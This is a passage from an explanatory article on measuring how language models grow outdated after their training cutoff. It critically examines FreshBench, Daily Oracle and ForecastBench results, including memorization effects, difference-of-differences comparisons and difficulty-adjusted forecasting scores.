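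If there are enough current labels to train a good model, however, the developer can test for staleness more directly by training a reference model on them. This is especially useful when the changed-relation term is large, because the developer then needs to know whether new labels would improve the model or only reproduce the same noise.

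## Language models after their training cutoff

A language model's training cutoff is the date of the latest text in its training data. Lazaridou and colleagues trained reference models for small language models, and Li and colleagues did so for somewhat larger ones. Training a large commercial model costs too much to repeat for every month of a test, so researchers have tried several substitutes.

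### Fresh text and event questions

*Is Your LLM Outdated?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced FreshBench, which tests language models on recently published text and on questions about events. The paper defines temporal generalization as a model's ability to handle past, present and future contexts.

For text, they measure how well a model predicts each token from the ones before it:

bits per character = −(Σᵢ log pᵢ) / (number of characters in the text)

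Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i, and a lower score is better. Dividing by the number of characters makes scores comparable between models that split text into tokens differently. Zhu and colleagues calculate the score every two months and fit a straight line to the scores. A positive slope means the model predicts newer text worse than older text.

The scores were stable on Wikipedia and tended to rise on BBC news, probably because about 98% of a sample of new Wikipedia text was about historical matters, while 92% of the BBC sample was about recent ones. On research preprints, the score fell sharply around March 2024. Zhu and colleagues suggest that researchers' writing had come to resemble the output of language models. If so, the later preprints were easier for any language model to predict, and an outdated model could have done better on them without learning anything.

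The 2,769 event questions come from Good Judgment Open, a forecasting website, and date from September 2015 to October 2024. A typical one asks which range a president's approval rating will fall in on a given date. Zhu and colleagues compared each model's accuracy on questions from before and after its release. They used the release date instead of the training cutoff to make sure no model had trained on the answers to the later questions.

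| Model | Before release | Soon after release | July–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 60% | 41% | 36% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 66% | 42% | 43% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 62% | 39% | 39% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 63% | 35% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 50% | 41% | 41% |
| Llama 2 7B (July 2023) | 27% | 27% | 24% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that powerful models start out ahead but tend to decline faster. However, they did not control for question difficulty, which varied a great deal by subject. In one of their analyses, accuracy was 55% on business questions and 84% on questions about leaders taking or leaving office. A change in the mix of subjects could therefore raise or lower accuracy by several points.

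The timing of the declines is also hard to explain by ageing. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 lost 19 points almost at once and only 5 more over the following year. GPT-4o, almost a year newer, scored only 3 points higher on the questions from July and August 2024. If the questions were spread evenly over the years, each two-month period would have about 50, which would give each score a standard error of about 7 points. GPT-4o could have had a moderate advantage that this test was too small to detect, but the results do not show a steady loss with age.

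The text results do not consistently support the conclusion either. Larger models deteriorated faster on Wikipedia, where the correlation between size and slope was 0.50. But the correlation was −0.04 on BBC news, where most of the content was new.

### Answers the model has already seen

If the models had already seen many of the answers to the older questions, one would expect their accuracy to fall suddenly at release. A question about the 2020 US election tests a forecaster's judgement if the forecaster answers in 2019, but a language model trained in 2023 can recall who won.

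Suppose a model remembers the outcomes of a share m of the older questions, and that its accuracy on outcomes it has not seen is a. If the older and newer questions are equally hard, then

accuracy on older questions = m + (1 − m)a

accuracy on newer questions = a

fall = m(1 − a)

The accuracy of the June 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 60% to 41%. Memorization would explain the entire fall, with no ageing and no harder questions, if the model had memorized the outcomes of about a third of the older questions (m = 0.19 / 0.59 = 0.32). The same explanation would require m = 0.43 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and m = 0 for Llama 2 7B.

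Leaked answers could make stronger models seem to lose accuracy faster over time, because stronger models memorize more of their training data. FreshBench does support the narrower conclusion that the strongest models had a larger advantage on questions whose answers were already public than on new questions.

Leaks are also hard to rule out by date, because developers often train a model further after its main training run, and this later training can include information from after the stated cutoff. Zhu and colleagues used the release date, which protects the later questions from this problem but not the earlier ones.

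### Supplying the missing news

Another substitute for retraining is to give the old model the information it lacks. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024) did this in *Are LLMs Prescient?* with Daily Oracle, a benchmark of questions that language models write from each day's news. The study uses 16,783 true/false questions and 14,727 multiple-choice questions about events from January 2020 to December 2024. One example is which streaming service would carry a certain film by May 2024.

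Dai and colleagues tested eight models in three ways:

- In the closed-book test, the model gets only the question.
- In the open-book test, a search program adds the five most relevant news articles from before a chosen date, and always from before the event.
- In the source-article test, the model gets the article from which the question was written, so it only has to find the answer.

In the closed-book test, average accuracy fell over the five years from 64.7% to 50.7% on true/false questions and from 58.3% to 51.7% on multiple choice. Some of the fall came from models declining to answer, which counted as wrong. Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B model scored 36.0% on the true/false questions of 2024, below the 50% expected from guessing.

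The open-book test measures fairly cleanly how much recent news helps. The same model answers the same questions, and only the date of the latest available article changes, so the difficulty of the questions cancels out. Mixtral did better on true/false questions with more recent articles, and its accuracy dropped noticeably once the events were later than the newest article it could use. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse with the articles than without them, possibly because some were irrelevant.

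Giving the models recent articles did not stop the overall decline in accuracy. With the source article, most models' accuracy approached 90% but still tended to fall over time. Dai and colleagues show these declines only as curves. If the models had fallen behind only because they lacked the news, supplying the answer should have kept their accuracy level. Refusals do not explain the remaining decline. Mixtral's refusal rate dropped from 14–28% to at most 4.2% with the source article, and its accuracy declined even when the researchers excluded refusals.

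Dai and colleagues attribute the remaining decline to outdated internal representations. A model trained on older text might misread a new name or a phrase whose meaning has changed. But the later articles could also have been harder to read, or the questions harder to answer from them. After September 2024, the team switched to newer language models to write and check the questions, which could have changed how hard the questions were. Lazaridou and colleagues found no effect of model age in their reading test, though their two models' cutoffs were only a year apart. A comparable test on Daily Oracle would give the source articles to otherwise similar models with different cutoffs and measure whether accuracy fell only for the older ones.

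The closed-book scores also fell over years that the models' training data covered. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a cutoff of April 2024, yet its true/false accuracy fell from 81.2% on events of 2020 to 74.4% on events of 2023. Dai and colleagues suggest that many training datasets may overrepresent the period up to September 2021, possibly in part because more websites have since blocked the programs that collect text. Accuracy would also fall if the questions about later years were harder.

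### Comparing models with different cutoffs

Two existing models with different cutoffs can partly replace the missing reference model. Suppose researchers test both on earlier questions, about a period that both models' training data cover, and on later questions, about a period that only the newer model's data cover. They can then calculate

extra loss = (older model's fall in accuracy) − (newer model's fall in accuracy)

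This is a difference of differences, so if the later questions are harder and lower both models' accuracy equally, the effect of difficulty cancels. Any constant advantage of the newer model also cancels, which matters because newer models usually differ from older ones in more than their training dates.

Dai and colleagues did not make this calculation, but we can make it from their yearly scores. The version of GPT-4 they tested has a training cutoff of April 2023, a year before Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. From the 2022 questions to the 2023 questions, GPT-4's multiple-choice accuracy fell 10.40 percentage points, from 66.76% to 56.36%, while Claude's fell 4.95 points, from 74.32% to 69.37%. GPT-4 therefore lost 5.45 points more than Claude.

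The next table shows the same calculation for other models and for true/false questions. A negative value means the older model's accuracy fell less than the newer one's.

| Older and newer model | Years compared | Extra loss, multiple choice | Extra loss, true/false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 2020 and 2022 | 2.05 points | −5.82 points |
| GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2022 and 2023 | 5.45 points | −3.85 points |
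| Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B | 2022 and 2023 | 1.11 points | 2.64 points |

The multiple-choice results all suggest that the older model had become outdated, but two of the three true/false results suggest the opposite. With roughly 3,000 questions of each type a year, sampling error could explain the smallest values but probably not those above 5 points. Both types of question come from the same articles, so being out of date is unlikely to have hurt GPT-4 on one type and helped it on the other. More likely, difficulty affected the two models differently on at least one type of question.

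Guessing scores about 50% on true/false questions, but this floor does not explain the conflicting results. GPT-4 had less accuracy to lose, since it scored only 60.36% on the true/false questions from 2022. But from 2022 to 2023 it kept all of its accuracy above 50%, while Claude kept 87% of its own.

Leaked answers make even the multiple-choice results harder to interpret. Claude was trained on text from 2023, which may have included some of that year's outcomes, while GPT-4 had to predict most of them. The extra loss includes any such advantage, which would not help Claude forecast anything new. Researchers could avoid this problem by using questions from after both cutoffs. They would still need earlier questions to measure how much better the newer model is in general, and the answers to those might be in both models' training data.

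### One difficulty value per question

Researchers can also estimate the difficulty of each question from many forecasters' answers to it. The Forecasting Research Institute does this in ForecastBench, a benchmark with 500 new questions every two weeks. Half concern data series, such as inflation expectations, and half come from prediction platforms. The models answer before the events happen, so their training data can't contain the outcomes.

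The original paper, *ForecastBench* (2024), used the Brier score, (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Raw scores are fair when everyone answers the same questions, but models released in different years do not. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, described a difficulty-adjusted score for such cases. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula:

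adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty

The institute estimates the difficulty of the data questions with a two-way fixed-effects model, which treats each score as the sum of a value for the forecaster and a value for the question. In this invented example, three models answer overlapping sets of questions.

| Model | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Raw average | Adjusted average |
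|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.10 | 0.20 | – | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Middle model | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| New model | – | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Difficulty | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.26 | | |

The old and middle models both scored 0.10 lower on question 2 than on question 1, so question 2 is harder by 0.10. The middle and new models both scored 0.10 lower on question 3 than on question 2, so question 3 is harder by another 0.10. The difficulty row gives the score a model of average ability would get, which here is the middle model's score. The old model has the highest raw average because it answered the easiest questions, but adjusting for difficulty reverses the order. Real scores never fit this pattern exactly, so the calculation finds the values that fit best.

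If the old and middle models had answered only questions 1 and 2, and the new model only question 3, no model would have answered questions from both periods. The new model's score of 0.22 could then mean a good forecast on a hard question or a poor forecast on an easy one. Adding any amount to question 3's difficulty and subtracting the same amount from the new model's own value would leave the fit to the data unchanged.

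Long chains of links are similarly weak, because an error in any link carries through to the end. Bastani and colleagues reported an adjusted score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. But the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024 and GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, so they had no questions in common, and the comparison depended entirely on the models in between.

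In April 2026, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, pointed out in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that the people and the AI systems had answered entirely different questions. By July, the institute was claiming in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the gap had probably closed. Good Judgment's reply, *Not So Fast*, adds that the extrapolation becomes less reliable every month.

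### When the linking models grow old

A more basic problem for measuring staleness is that the method assumes each forecaster's ability stays the same, so it attributes any shared decline to harder questions. Suppose question 3 in the example comes from a later year, and 0.04 of the 0.10 increase in the models' scores came from outdated knowledge. The calculation would still attribute the full 0.10 to difficulty, and the adjusted scores would not show the models' staleness.

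According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis by a pseudonymous forum author, the institute limits this error by excluding models more than a year past their training cutoff when it estimates difficulty. The estimates can still be affected by up to a year of model ageing.

Prediction-market questions have a better reference, the market price. ForecastBench's main leaderboard measures the difficulty of such a question by the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts are due. Because traders keep this price up to date, subtracting its score from an old model's gives something close to an adaptation gap, provided the model has not seen the price. But ForecastBench normally shows competitors on this leaderboard a price about ten days old, and a model that copied it would appear current however old its training data were. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994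 with the prices it saw.

The effect of seeing the price is large. The institute reports results on the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, introduced in March 2026:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

A forecaster that always answers 50% scores 50, and one with perfect foresight scores 100. Dominus calculates that, as of August 2026, the institute's own test models scored 51.5 on market questions without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price as the forecast would have scored 70.9.

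Even the adjusted index can fall when no forecaster has become worse. On market questions, the superforecasters' index dropped from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, though they had made all their forecasts two years earlier. The formula adds back the average difficulty of all the questions, which had risen by 37% as harder questions were added. Subtracting the market's score from theirs without adding back the average gives about −0.017 on both dates.

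Subtracting the market's Brier score can also overcorrect for difficulty. Dominus estimates that when the market's score is 0.10 higher on one question than on another, the average forecaster's is only about 0.067 higher. Subtracting the full 0.10 makes that forecaster look about 0.033 better on the harder question. If later questions were harder for the market by the same 0.10, ageing could therefore worsen a model's Brier score by up to about 0.033 without worsening its adjusted score.
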